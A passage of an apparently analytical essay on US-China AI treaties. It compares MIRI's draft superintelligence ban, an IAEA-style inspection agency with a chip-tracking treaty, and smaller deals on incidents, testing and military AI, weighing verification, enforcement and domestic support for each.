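DuPont came to support limits on CFCs because it expected to sell substitutes, but AI companies have no substitute for more powerful AI. The United States and China have also each weakened their own rules out of fear of the other. Baker and colleagues report that technology lobbyists in Washington helped turn Congress against safety rules by warning that these would give America's lead to China. The Chinese government also retreated from stricter proposals, amid arguments that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

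That evidence comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, before the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the industry to pace itself. American voters also tell pollsters they prefer caution, but even Amodei rejects a full pause. A chip maker such as Nvidia might welcome verification if it reopened the Chinese market, but oppose a ban on large training runs because customers would need fewer chips.

An American president would also need two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. He could make an executive agreement without the Senate, but his successor could drop it just as easily, and China would take that into account.

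### Three kinds of agreement

The proposals differ widely in how much they would require of the two governments. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, have drafted a treaty to ban it. Other proposals would create an inspection agency modelled on the IAEA and a treaty on chips modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The least demanding proposals cover incidents, testing or military use.

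| Condition | MIRI's draft treaty | Inspection agency and chip treaty | Deals on incidents, testing or military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | Both must fear superintelligence itself | Concern about misuse and secret training may be enough | Fear of accidents, terrorists or accidental war is enough |
| Verification | Possible at large sites, doubtful at small hidden ones | Possible for large data centres and chip sales | Easiest for testing, very hard for military use |
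| Few actors or a controllable input | Good now, worse as algorithms improve | Good while countries need imported chips | A few companies matter most for incidents and testing |
| Fair share | Existing AI stays available, but the American lead is in dispute | Members get chips and other help | Little to share |
| Penalty | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force | Loss of imported chips | Mostly embarrassment |
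| Support at home | Would end the leading companies' main plans | Companies would resist inspections but might gain sales | Easiest to win |

### MIRI's draft treaty

The November 2025 draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would cover new models well behind today's best, though people could keep using existing ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic would take about two years to reach the 10^24 limit, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use until algorithms improved.

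The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise keep making the limit on computing less effective. Scher and colleagues dislike the ban but see no way to avoid it. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments could interview them and keep track of where they worked. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers might pursue a different approach to AI without being noticed.

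An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as its first members, would run the treaty. It could require a country to open a site to inspectors within 24 hours, but only by consensus, so either founder could block an inspection of itself. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would keep their own spies, but the two countries whose cheating would matter most would still be the hardest to inspect. A veto over inspections is worse than the veto over punishment that Baruch attacked in 1946, because it can keep others from learning what happened.

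If sanctions failed, the draft would allow countries to sabotage or bomb a project that was heading for superintelligence, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this power explicitly would strengthen deterrence and make the power harder to abuse. It might work against a small country, but it is hard to believe that either nuclear power would keep a promise not to retaliate after an attack on its own territory.

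Some critics would rather wait until the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as new training. They answer fears of a surveillance state by arguing that a race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison is fair if the alternative is an unregulated race, but a milder agreement might partly avoid both dangers.

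They want other countries included because they guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

A member could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions, so a determined country might not comply. As a possible safeguard, Scher and colleagues mention letting American and Chinese officials permanently shut off each other's AI chips. This would make leaving less attractive, but each government would have to trust its rival with that power.

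The draft answers more of the practical questions than most proposals do, and Scher and colleagues think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. Its weakest point is that both governments must be worried enough to accept the halt it proposes, which no drafting can ensure. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither was worried enough in 2025, and neither has moved towards a halt since.

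### An IAEA or a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI

Belfield's plan would begin with national rules. Companies would tell their governments about large training runs, protect their models from theft and share the results of safety tests. An international agency would align these national rules and eventually inspect data centres. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give each advanced chip an identity number, track its ownership and allow random checks. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips.

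This plan offers a stronger incentive than most treaties, since nearly every country wants the chips. It could also grow gradually from existing export controls and testing institutes. But when Belfield wrote in September 2024, the plan relied partly on an executive order that required American companies to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The nuclear comparison has a deeper problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the superpowers keep their bombs, but the greatest danger from AI comes from the countries already in the lead. A chip treaty that restrained everyone else would not slow the main race, and one that made China depend on American approval would look to Beijing like the Baruch Plan.

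A defender could answer that a race with fewer competitors is safer, and that the United States and China may both want to keep advanced AI from spreading, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. Limiting its spread would be a real gain, especially against terrorists, but a weak reason for other countries to accept permanent inferiority unless they received the promised benefits.

### Smaller agreements

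A deal on AI incidents, such as the warning channel that the two governments announced in September, needs little trust because a warning is useful even if some accidents stay secret. There is little to inspect, and a government that doesn't report an accident faces no real penalty.

An agreement on testing would go further. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring companies to test, before they release a new model widely, how much it would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would need to confirm that the company had tested the same model it later released, which is easier than searching a country for hidden chips. Both governments want to keep such weapons from terrorists, so this agreement has the best prospects of the three. It would not stop a company from using an untested model internally, and Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that tests can miss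 dangers nobody has thought of.

Limits on military AI would matter more and be much harder to check. From outside, a drone that waits for a human order looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. Inspectors would have to examine the code inside working weapons, which neither military is likely to allow, so a promise to keep humans in charge would depend mostly on each side's fear of mistakes.

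Small deals could also give governments an excuse to stop there. Scher and colleagues nevertheless propose to build up to their treaty in stages, beginning with openness and confidence-building measures, which is much the same starting point as that of people who want only modest agreements. The two groups disagree about how much time there is. The American-Soviet hotline came nine years before the first limits on long-range missiles. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year for nine years, training a given AI system would take about one twenty-thousandth of the computing power it takes now.
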